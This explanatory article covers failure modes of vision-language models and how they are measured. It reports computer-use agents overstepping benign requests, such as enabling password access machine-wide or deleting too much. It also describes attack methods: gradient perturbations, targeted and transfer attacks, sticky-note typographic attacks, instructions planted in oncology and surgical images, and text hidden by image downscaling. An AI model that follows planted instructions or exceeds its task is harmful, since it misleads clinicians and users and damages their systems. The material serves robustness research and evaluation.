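Suppose someone keeps sugar in an old coffee jar and photographs it with the label still on. A person who sees white crystals through the glass will discount the label, but a CLIP-type encoder may not. It learned by matching images to captions, which often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name over a shop or the title on a book. Reading those words is an efficient way to find the right caption, and the training doesn't teach the encoder to distinguish a picture of a thing from a picture of its name.

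In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues found that some individual units in CLIP's image encoder responded to photographs of a subject, to drawings of it and to its written name.

Two-number vectors like those used earlier for the receipt can illustrate this, with "a jar of sugar" as (1, 0) and "a jar of coffee" as (0, 1). Without the jar's label, the photo might have the vector (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to sugar. If the printed word shifts it to (0.6, 0.8), the similarity to sugar falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the similarity to coffee rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The software then files the photo under coffee, even though the sugar is as visible as before. Researchers call it a typographic attack when someone exploits this on purpose, but here the owner caused the mistake accidentally by reusing a coffee jar.

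Models that write answers can do more with an image than compare two vectors, and the evidence that harmless words mislead them is weaker. Vo, Dang and colleagues added the subject's name to their altered pictures, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes. Counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. That is a meaningful drop for models that already got most answers wrong, but it does not show how the word caused it. The word may have changed the encoder's output, or the language model may have read it correctly and recalled that the Adidas logo has three stripes. The researchers favor the second explanation.

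### Questions that assume something false

An employee who uploads a receipt for 18.00 might mistakenly type "lunch, 78.00, what date is this?" The model can give the right date without correcting the total. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tests this kind of failure with 9,300 question-and-answer pairs built on 3,100 images. False premises are one of its five categories, and the others include questions about details hidden from view and requests for unsafe help. Each image has one question that contains only the problem, one that combines the problem with something answerable, and one that is entirely answerable. In one example, the first question is whether four elephants are visible, when the number is wrong, and the second is what large object lies on the ground in front of the four elephants.

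GPT-5 handled 63% of the false premises correctly when they stood alone but only 14% in mixed questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 38%, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 88% to 40%. A mixed question counted as correct only if the model answered the valid part and corrected the false one. In the other 86% of cases, GPT-5 may often have given no false information, for example by naming the object on the ground correctly and saying nothing about the elephants. These models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

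Telling GPT-5 when to correct a premise raised its score on mixed questions to only 18%. Training worked much better. After fine-tuning on 1,300 examples, the small open model InternVL3-2B improved from 10% to 82% on test questions built the same way as the training examples. The training also lowered its accuracy on fully answerable questions from 77% to 70%.

A false premise is harder to reject when something in the picture resembles the object the question assumes. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the false premise from that of the resemblance, using 258 photographs. For each photo, a model chose a visible object and an absent one that looks similar, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The study tested ten models on four kinds of question, with five of the models also tested in reasoning mode. The table gives examples for a photo that contains a newspaper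 but no magazine or television, with accuracy averaged over all 15 setups.

| Question | Correct response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Is there a magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% |
| Is the television to the left of the newspaper? | There is no television | 72.8% |
| Is the magazine to the left of the newspaper? | There is no magazine | 43.5% |

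Compared with the plain question about the newspaper, resemblance alone lowered the score by about 20 points and a false premise alone by about 25. Together they lowered it by 54, more than the sum of their separate effects.

Turning on reasoning made this worse in the five models that Wang and colleagues ran both ways. Accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 60.9% to 40.2%, and Qwen3.5-Plus dropped from 74.8% to 36.8%. The researchers' explanation is that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more room to build weak visual cues into evidence for the absent object. The effect of reasoning evidently depends on the task, since it helped slightly with altered counts in *CounterCount*. Kim and colleagues found that asking GPT-5 to think step by step raised its score on single false premises from 63% to 74% but left its score on mixed questions at 14%.

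However, I would not treat every one of these answers as a hallucination. Someone who asks which side of the picture the magazine is on, when it shows only a newspaper, may well mean the newspaper. An answer that gives the newspaper's position could be useful, even though the benchmark counts it as wrong.

### Irrelevant pictures and sentences

Extra material can also cause mistakes when it is irrelevant to the question. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Liu, Chen and colleagues built 8,100 samples by adding distractions to science questions. The added pictures were computer-generated landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects, and the added sentences ranged from irrelevant to misleading. In one sample, the statement that the Earth is flat comes just before a question about whether an object is scratchy or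 shiny.

The strongest models lost little accuracy, with OpenAI's o4-mini never dropping more than 1.9 points and GPT-4o never more than 2.2. But a distracting hint lowered the small InternVL2-2B's score from 91.4% to 82.4%. Since even these older leading models did well, there is little reason to expect irrelevant detail to be a major problem for current ones on questions this simple. Some of the scores may be inflated, because InternVL2 and LLaVA had trained on the original science questions.

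Distracting text did more damage than images in this test, but an open Qwen2-VL model showed the opposite pattern on a second set of questions, about real-world photographs. It fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with distracting text and to 57.0% with an unrelated image. An extra image sometimes helped. One reasoning model, VL-Rethinker, gained 6 points when the researchers inserted an image next to the original. Contradictory hints lowered VL-Rethinker's score by 3.0 points, irrelevant ones by 1.3 and complete non sequiturs not at all, so part of what Liu, Chen and colleagues measured is the effect of false statements.

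Instructions to ignore irrelevant information gave mixed results. In one test, they raised the smallest Qwen2-VL model's score from 63.3% to 73.8% but lowered a larger version's score from 83.1% to 81.4%.

### Harmless requests to agents that read screens

A computer-use agent is a model that receives screenshots and returns clicks, keystrokes and commands. If it misreads a screenshot, it can take the wrong action, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful steps that an agent took deliberately after misjudging what the user wanted. They excluded slips caused by misreading the screen because they expect better models to make fewer of them.

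In one example, a user asks for an account with limited privileges on a computer that people log into remotely. The request is harmless and nobody has planted an instruction, but the agent edits the login settings and turns on password access for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to break into.

To find more such cases, the researchers started from 66 harmless desktop tasks. A language model proposed harms that could plausibly occur during each task and reworded the request slightly to make them more likely, which produced 361 starting points. The agent carried out each request. If it did no harm, a model analyzed the record of the run and reworded the request again, up to ten times. Other models rejected wordings that were unrealistic or that openly asked for the harm.

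When GPT-5 did the rewording, Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually did something harmful from 72.5% of the starting points for operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those for tasks involving several applications. The more capable Claude Opus 4.5, tested on a smaller sample of 120, did so from 85.0% and 86.7% respectively. For Haiku, about one starting point in ten led to harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful cases they checked, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

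Like scores on ImageNet-A, these percentages come from a search for inputs that cause failures, so they don't measure how often accidents happen in ordinary use. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed further rewording after the first attempt. For Haiku and OpenAI's Operator, the study also kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. The study does show that changing a few innocent words in a safe request can lead to harmful behavior. For instance, vague requests to clean something up led agents to delete too much. The newest agent in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, still did harm from 80% and 70% of the starting points that had produced the worst results with Haiku.

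### Which errors come back

Whether an error recurs on the same input depends partly on how the software picks each token. Suppose that a model looking at a washed-out total gives the first digit a probability of 0.55 of being a 7 and 0.45 of being a 1. Software that always takes the likeliest token will return 78.00 every time. Software that draws in proportion to the probabilities will return 18.00 in 45% of runs. Many systems use a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At the temperature of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, the chance of a 7 becomes

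$$\frac{0.55^{10}}{0.55^{10}+0.45^{10}}\approx 0.88.$$

When a model gives several answers similar probabilities, its output varies from run to run unless the temperature is very low. A wrong answer with a much higher probability than the alternatives recurs at almost any temperature.

Expectation errors seem to persist when the question is repeated. When Vo, Dang and colleagues ran each experiment five times, mean accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. Answers to individual images may still have changed between runs, but an operator cannot expect to fix the problem by asking again. Switching models may not help with damaged images either. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the alterations that caused the worst failures were largely the same across models, so a second model may not catch the first one's misreading of a badly resampled receipt.

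The same type of failure can also recur across different inputs without repeating on any one of them. Gupta and colleagues used language models to sort robot failures into groups such as failed grasps, wrong tools and misidentified objects. A developer who knows that dropped objects are common can collect more data on situations where they occur, even if no two drops look alike.

The actions of computer-use agents are harder to predict. Jones and colleagues took 117 requests that had led to confirmed harm and ran each one three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the requests caused harm in at least one of the three runs. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 41%. That could mean that 41% of the requests cause harm on every run and the rest never do, or that every request has a 16% chance of causing harm on each run, since $1-0.84^3\approx 0.41$. In the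 second case, five trial runs of a request would all be harmless about 42% of the time, and an operator could then approve a request that causes harm in roughly one run out of six.

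## How attackers cause mistakes on purpose

Saxena and colleagues found that most mild damage to a photo barely lowers a model's accuracy. But an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate an equally small change that lowers it far more.

### Small changes to many pixels

An attacker starts with an image $x$, a question $q$ and the correct answer $y$. Under the standard rules that Gilmer and colleagues criticized, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to the image that makes the loss $L(x+\delta,q,y)$ as high as possible while keeping $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$, which means that no color value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 16.

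Attackers approximate the solution with projected gradient steps. The gradient of the loss shows, for each color value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. Each step moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\bigl(\delta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\bigr).$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ reduces any change larger than the limit $\epsilon$ back to that limit. With $\alpha=2$ and $\epsilon=16$, a color value of 120 might rise by 2 at each step until it reaches 136, where it stays unless the gradient changes direction.

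Changing one pixel by 16 levels has almost no effect, but a gradient attack changes all the pixels at once, each in the direction that raises the loss. The 912-by-672 version of the receipt has about 1.84 million color values. For small changes $\delta_i$, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. If every $g_i$ has the same size $g$, moving all $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction raises the loss by $\epsilon n g$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by only about $\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,g$. For this image, the deliberate change therefore has about 1,360 times the effect. The true ratio will differ because real models are not linear and their gradients vary across the image, but the calculation shows why a model can tolerate camera noise and fail on a deliberate change that looks similar.

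The method suits images because attackers can change color values, but not words, a little at a time. In *When Images Fool AI Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, researcher Ashwinee Panda says choosing the right words is harder than changing a few pixels.

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient, so most attackers can do this only with open models. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, this way in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, so an operator can't infer a model's resistance to attack from its accuracy on clean images.

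### Moving an image toward a chosen meaning

The attack above is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and minimizes the loss on that answer instead. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* that most attacks on large VLMs focus on the vision encoder or the projection and leave the language model alone.

Zini and colleagues did this with four small open models. Their targeted attack starts from a source image $x$ and a target image $x_t$, and brings the encoder's output $v$ for the first close to its output for the second:

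$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert v(x+\delta)-v(x_t)\rVert^2.$$

If the attack works, the language model receives nearly the same vectors as it would for the target image and describes that image instead. In one example, Granite-Vision reported an ambulance when given a picture that still looked like a military tank.

The researchers paired 1,000 ImageNet photos with random targets and ran 50 attack steps on each. With changes limited to 5% of the color range (about 13 of 255 levels), the targeted attack succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the limit to 51 levels raised the rate for Qwen to 25%, but added less than five points for Granite and FastVLM and nothing for Phi. Changes that large would also be hard to hide from a person.

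Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, even at the smallest limit. Moving an image's vectors away from their starting point is easier than moving them to a particular target. However, an attack counted as successful whenever another language model judged that the new one-sentence description differed in meaning from the original. Zini and colleagues give no comparable figure for random noise, so some of these successes may come from ordinary variation in how models describe a picture.

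The attack took about 100 seconds per image for Qwen on a single high-end graphics processor. An attack through the whole model took more than 20 minutes and still failed. The main obstacle is that the attacker needs access to the exact encoder, but developers often reuse encoders. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL share one, so an image prepared on the small model might also mislead the large one. Zini and colleagues left such tests to future work.

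### Attacking a model from the outside

Attackers cannot compute gradients for Claude or GPT, but they can prepare an image on open models and hope that it also works on these models. This may work because different encoders learn from similar pictures and captions, and each has to give similar vectors to pictures of similar things. A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder will probably do nothing to another, so a change that makes several encoders encode the image like the target scene is more likely to affect one that the attacker has never examined.

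Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on recent commercial models in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. An older method that used one open encoder at a time succeeded on at most 3% of images. Their method, which used four CLIP encoders together, succeeded on 60% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two open models of other types raised the rate for GPT-6 Astra to 73%, which supports the idea that variety among the stand-in models helps.

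In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) studied what stops an image from transferring. They found that ten vision encoders weighted quite different regions of the same picture, so an attacker may use the allowed change on regions to which the victim model gives little weight. Their method first uses a model's answers to estimate which regions matter. When those answers came from an open model, the attack did not need to query the commercial model before the final test. The table shows results from both studies on 100 pairs of images, with a limit of 16 levels.

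| Study | Model attacked | Description resembled the target scene | Description matched every target keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 20% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 48% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 93% | 19% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 16% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 10% |

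The last two columns differ so much because a loose resemblance counts as a success in the first of them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required only an automatic similarity score of at least 0.3. People who checked 300 of the automatic verdicts agreed with 94% of them, so the images clearly changed what the models described. But the descriptions usually matched the general scene the attacker wanted without all its details.

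Letting the attacker query the commercial model itself, using 121 queries per image, raised the success rates by only four to six percentage points. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the estimate of which image regions matter lowered the success rate of this version of the attack from 70% to 19%.

Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that an older attack, M-Attack, succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhao and colleagues found that it succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two groups used different setups, which may explain some of the reversal, but an operator who upgrades a model would be wise to test it again. Reasoning about the image did not give much protection either. OpenAI's o3 sometimes noted suspicious artifacts in a picture but still described the scene the attacker intended.

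Transfer attacks work poorly when the change has to be very small. With a limit of 4 levels, every attack that Zhao and colleagues evaluated was weak on the GPT-6 models. The studies are also poor evidence about receipts, because the experiments replaced whole scenes. A forger who wants 78.00 needs one digit to change while the café's name, the date and everything else stay the same. For now, changing the digit with a pen is easier and probably more reliable.

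Some attackers use no stand-in model and instead try many versions of an image on the real one. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) changed the fine patterns in pictures, such as textures and edges, to make Qwen2-VL-7B mistake real photos for generated ones and the reverse. Each attack had up to five rounds. In each round, the software tried 20 random changes and kept the one that moved the model's verdict furthest in the desired direction.

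The attack lowered the share of real photos that the model called real from 91% to 87%, and raised the share of generated images that it called real from 83% to 87%. These effects are small. The 83% is more worrying than the attack, because it means that someone could usually have passed off a generated image as a photo without altering it. The largest effect was on a set of tiny photos, 32 pixels square, where the share called real fell from 89% to 72%.

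The same approach changed captions, but on average by much less than the researchers aimed for. More rounds might have worked better but would have required more queries. The search ran separately on each model, so the study shows what an attacker with access to a model's answers can do, but not whether one altered image would mislead several models.

### Misleading words

A typographic attack requires no calculation. The attacker deliberately puts a misleading word in the camera's view, as the owner of the coffee jar did by accident.

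In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photos, each showing an everyday object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They digitally covered the writing to make a clean copy of each photo, then asked models to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's original CLIP encoders fell from 99% to 34%.

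The notes affected VLMs that write answers to very different degrees. LLaVA models use that same vulnerable encoder, but accuracy fell to 58% for the version with 7 billion parameters and only to 85% for the one with 34 billion. GPT-4o lost about 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a stronger language model can partly compensate for a weak encoder. However, they saw no clear gain when they gave LLaVA an encoder that resisted the notes better.

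Encoders with the same design scored from 68% to 92% on the attacked photos, depending on which collection of images and captions they were trained on.

The attack requires only a pen and a sticky note, and it works on models the attacker knows nothing about. It works less well when the note is small. The test was also somewhat easier for the attacker than real use would be, because the question offered the misleading word as one of two answers. A model asked to describe a clock in its own words might mention a note reading "taxi" without calling the clock a taxi.

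### Instructions in medical images and other files

Like typographic attacks, planted instructions use the model's ability to read, but they tell the model what to do instead of making a false claim about what the image shows.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models would miss a lesion when instructed to report that the organ was healthy. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photos of skin. The researchers asked the models to describe each image with and without the instruction, which they put in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in another image just before it. A doctor then checked whether each answer mentioned the lesion.

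| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column of percentages shows accidental errors, which Clusmann and colleagues subtract to calculate the attack success rate. For GPT-4o, they report a rate of 67% (89% minus 22%). Without that subtraction, the rate would include cancers that the model would have missed anyway.

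The table combines typed instructions with those in images, so it does not measure the effect of images alone. Instructions in an earlier image did less harm overall. Hiding the text had mixed results. Dark gray letters on a nearly black background worked about as well as clearly visible ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but they lowered the miss rate from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus. The 14% is below Claude 3 Opus's ordinary miss rate, a sign of how unstable results from 18 patients can be.

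These models date from 2024, and some newer ones resist better, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in the tests by Liu, Xu and colleagues.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the medical work to 100 video clips of operations. Misleading text that stayed on screen for the whole clip lowered accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Text that appeared only briefly at the start lowered Gemini's accuracy to 71%.

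Zhang and colleagues call all of this prompt injection, but their more detailed study of bleeding used a false statement that no bleeding had occurred, which is closer to a typographic attack. Gemini recognized bleeding in 77% of cases when the statement filled the usual overlay, down from 100%, and in 93% when the researchers disguised it as information from the recording device. The disguise did not weaken the attack on o4-mini-high, which recognized only half the cases either way.

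The researchers also asked the models to judge the blood's color, flow, source and quantity before deciding whether there was bleeding. Those judgments got worse too, with o4-mini-high's accuracy on flow falling from 73% to 37%. The false text apparently affected what the model reported seeing as well as its final answer, but this part of the study used only ten clips.

Planted text must be legible to the model. Cisco tested this in an experiment described in *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) and in a company blog post by Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues. The team sent 1,000 harmful requests to four models, either as typed text or as pictures of text, and counted a success whenever the answer gave any useful help. At a font size of 6 pixels, between 0.3% and 24% of the pictures succeeded, depending on the model. The success rate rose quickly up to about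 10 pixels and then leveled off.

Heavy blur reduced the attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 16.4% to 0.7%, and rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate on every model except GPT-4o. These rates may be low because a model couldn't read the request or because it read the request and refused. Refusal probably explains much of GPT-4o's result, since it helped with 35.6% of the typed requests but only 7.7% of those in clearly legible pictures. The experiment also doesn't show whether a stranger's text can override a user's task, because the picture contained the request itself.

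These results mean that any image quality that lets the expense assistant read an 18.00 in small print will also let it read a malicious command printed at the same size. Poor image quality doesn't reliably block such commands either. In Cisco's follow-up post, *Reading Between the Pixels*, the team made small, controlled changes to degraded pictures of text so that a model would interpret them as closer to the original words.

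### Text that appears after resizing

An attacker can also try to hide text from the person who checks the file, so that it appears only in the smaller copy the model receives. Software that shrinks an image calculates each new pixel from a group of old ones, and some methods use only part of the group.

Suppose the software reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 16. In one block, fifteen pixels have a brightness of 250, which is almost white, and one has a brightness of 50. A person looking at the full-size picture sees something close to the average, 237.5. Software that averages the block produces a pixel of that brightness, but software that keeps only one of the 16 pixels produces a dark one if it keeps the 50. Across many blocks, these dark pixels can form letters in the smaller image that are hard to notice in the original.

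This attack takes little computation, but the attacker has to know how the service resizes images. Output sizes can be discovered, as Vohra and Xu did for several commercial services. The hidden text may vanish if the service changes its resizing method, someone crops the picture first, or the software averages all the pixels. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that preprocessing and resolution affect how vulnerable a system is, but their experiment did not include this kind of hidden text. The arithmetic shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work on a current service.

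### What different attackers can do

A user who supplies the image has the most control. A dishonest expense claimant can set every pixel in the file, choose the best of several photos and try again after a failure. Attacks that search by repeated queries, like the one by Vice and colleagues, suit such a claimant best. But the claimant may learn only whether the expense assistant paid, which gives the search much less information than a full description or a score out of ten would. Each attempt also leaves a file under the claimant's name.

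An attacker who relies on someone else to upload an image usually gets one attempt, never sees the answer, and may not know which model will process the image or what the user will ask. The hospital studies describe several ways such an attacker could reach a model. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals receive scans from outside providers on discs or through servers, some of them poorly protected, and that a malicious browser extension could alter what a doctor sends to a model. Zhang and colleagues consider the connection between the endoscope and the model the most likely point of attack in the operating room. Cisco's examples of where a malicious image could appear include web pages, advertisements and receipts.

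A third-party attacker has an advantage in using words, because they can work on any model that reads well. A pixel attack has to transfer to the victim's model and reach it more or less intact. That is feasible if the attacker can alter a digital scan, but if the victim photographs a paper receipt, the faint color changes would first have to survive the printer, the lighting and the phone's camera. A printed line of text would still be readable in the photo whenever the receipt's total is.

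An attacker who doesn't control the image file can alter the physical scene, for example by putting a note beside an object or stickers on a stop sign. The stop-sign stickers are an older trick that Communications of the ACM mentions among the best-known attacks. A physical change can exceed 16 levels of color, but it covers only part of the picture, and the camera may capture it from far away, at an angle or out of focus. Smaller notes did less harm in the sticky-note photos, and blur and rotation made the text less effective in Cisco's tests.

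Physical attacks can still work under such conditions. Zini and colleagues cite work by Zhang, Wang and colleagues on self-driving systems, in which attacks on VLMs made vehicles leave their intended path in 70% of physical trials. The attacker has to visit the place and leave something that passers-by can see and remove. Until someone removes it, it can mislead every camera that passes, including those of people the attacker didn't intend to target.

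## Measuring error rates and measuring resistance to attack

An operator can test how often the expense assistant misreads the receipts that employees normally submit, or how often an attacker can make it misread one. Both tests produce a percentage, and a system can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

Write $f(x,q)$ for the model's answer to an image $x$ and a question $q$, and $y$ for the correct answer. Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $D$ be the mix of inputs that the system receives in use. The average-case error is the expected loss over that mix:

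$$R_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)\sim D}\bigl[\ell(f(x,q),y)\bigr].$$

Now let an attacker replace each image with any version from a set $A(x)$ of allowed changes. The worst-case error is

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)\sim D}\Bigl[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(f(x',q),y)\Bigr].$$

Because the attack measure takes the maximum over an image's allowed versions, one misread version makes the whole image count as a failure, however rare that version is. For example, a model might read ten receipts with 1,000 allowed versions each. It misreads every version of one receipt, exactly one version of six others, and no version of the remaining three. The error rate is 10.06% if the versions are picked at random and 70% if an attacker picks them.

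The tester has to decide what $D$ and $A(x)$ contain. $D$ can change after the test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, which can alter how the images look. It also describes feedback loops, in which a model's output changes its later inputs. If the expense assistant keeps rejecting dim photos, for instance, employees will send brighter ones. $A(x)$ comes from the threat model. It is exactly defined if the attacker may change each color value by at most 16 levels, but if a stranger can print anything at the foot of a receipt, it includes every sentence that fits there. Tamponi and colleagues argue that calling a system robust means little unless someone specifies which part of its performance must stay stable and under which changes.

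### Measures of ordinary error

Accuracy is the simplest measure of average-case error, and it is more useful when the operator reports it separately for each condition. Suppose the assistant reads 99% of flatbed scans correctly but only 60% of dim phone photos. If 95% of uploads are scans and 5% are dim photos, overall accuracy is about 97%. If employees switch to their phones and dim photos rise to half of uploads, overall accuracy drops to 79.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

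Accuracy also treats all wrong answers alike. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that picks out harmless videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks some harmless ones too. The shoplifting system may need high recall, meaning it catches most shoplifters, even if it raises false alarms. An expense team might likewise count overpayments separately from underpayments, since employees will complain about underpayments but not overpayments.

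Corruption error measures how a model copes with damaged images compared with a reference model. It comes from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 types of damage, such as noise and fog, to ImageNet photos at five levels of severity. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on damage type $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}.$$

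A model with error rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% has a corruption error of 0.5 if the reference model's rates are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Dividing by the reference model's rates keeps the hardest types of damage from dominating an average over all 15 types. However, an operator cannot tell from the 0.5 that the model got 30% of these images wrong.

Small details of a test can change a model's error rate more than the image damage being tested. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) ran a classifier on ImageNet photos with heavy noise. It got 57% right when software added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the published copies, which are compressed image files. It recognized one noisy photo of a space shuttle with 99% confidence but called the compressed copy a submarine. Neither picture had been attacked, and people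 can hardly see the difference between them.

A hallucination rate depends on whether the tester counts claims or answers. If each answer makes ten claims about a picture and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, the rate is 2% per claim, but about 18% of answers contain at least one false claim. A model can lower its rate per answer by making fewer claims, so testers comparing models should also consider what the answers leave out.

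The choice of test cases matters just as much. Developers describe the tests they ran on a new model in a system card. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the hallucination rate is the share of responses with any factual error. The test uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and OpenAI warns that errors should be much less common in actual use. Such a rate can show that one model improves on another, but it doesn't estimate $R_{\text{avg}}$. It also covers factual errors in general rather than errors in describing images.

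Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To compute the expected calibration error, the tester sorts $n$ answers into groups by confidence, and then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

If the assistant is 95% confident about 80 receipts and reads 76 of them correctly, its confidence matches its accuracy for that group. If it is 90% confident about 20 others and reads only 12 correctly, the gap is 30 points, and the overall calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.06. Even a calibration error of zero would not protect against an attacker, because the assistant would still be wrong about one in twenty of the receipts it reads with 95% confidence, and an attacker can look for those.

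### What 3,000 correct readings prove

Imagine that the assistant reads all of 3,000 test receipts correctly. If its true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001.$$

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. For any large test without failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the 95% upper bound. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

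This bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative of actual use. If the 3,000 photos show only 300 receipts, ten times each, and the model is always either right on all ten photos of a receipt or wrong on all ten, the test has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%. If every receipt came from one office, the test is weak evidence about receipts from other offices.

The bound doesn't apply to receipts that someone has prepared as an attack. Genuine receipts might never contain a command addressed to expense software, in which case a model that followed every such command would pass this test as easily as one that ignored them all.

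### The denominator of an attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but researchers count attempts and goals in different ways. In a made-up test, a model reads 900 of 1,000 unaltered receipts correctly. A tester then makes ten altered versions of each of those 900, for 9,000 attempts. The model misreads 540 of the altered versions, which come from 270 different receipts. On 90 versions, from 45 receipts, it returns the exact amount the attacker wanted.

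| What the tester counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions read as the attacker's chosen amount | 9,000 attempts | 1% |
| Receipts with at least one version read as that amount | 900 receipts | 5% |
| Altered versions misread in any way | 9,000 attempts | 6% |
| Receipts with at least one misread version | 900 receipts | 30% |
| Receipts misread either before or after alteration | 1,000 receipts | 37% |

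A paper could report any of these as the attack success rate. The last one includes 100 receipts that the model misread without any attack. Subtracting it from 100% gives the robust accuracy, 63%, the share of all receipts that the model reads correctly both unaltered and in every altered version tried.

The denominator also matters for the 67% attack success rate that Clusmann and colleagues reported for GPT-4o in their oncology study. The model missed 22% of lesions without the planted instruction, so the instruction could cause new misses only in the other 78% of cases. Assuming the model would still miss every lesion it missed before, the instruction worked in 67/78, or 86%, of the cases where it could.

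### More attempts

An attacker who can try again cares less about the success rate of a single attempt than about the chance of succeeding at least once. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, that chance is

$$S_k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a probability of $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once, even though the same error rate looked excellent after 3,000 correct readings.

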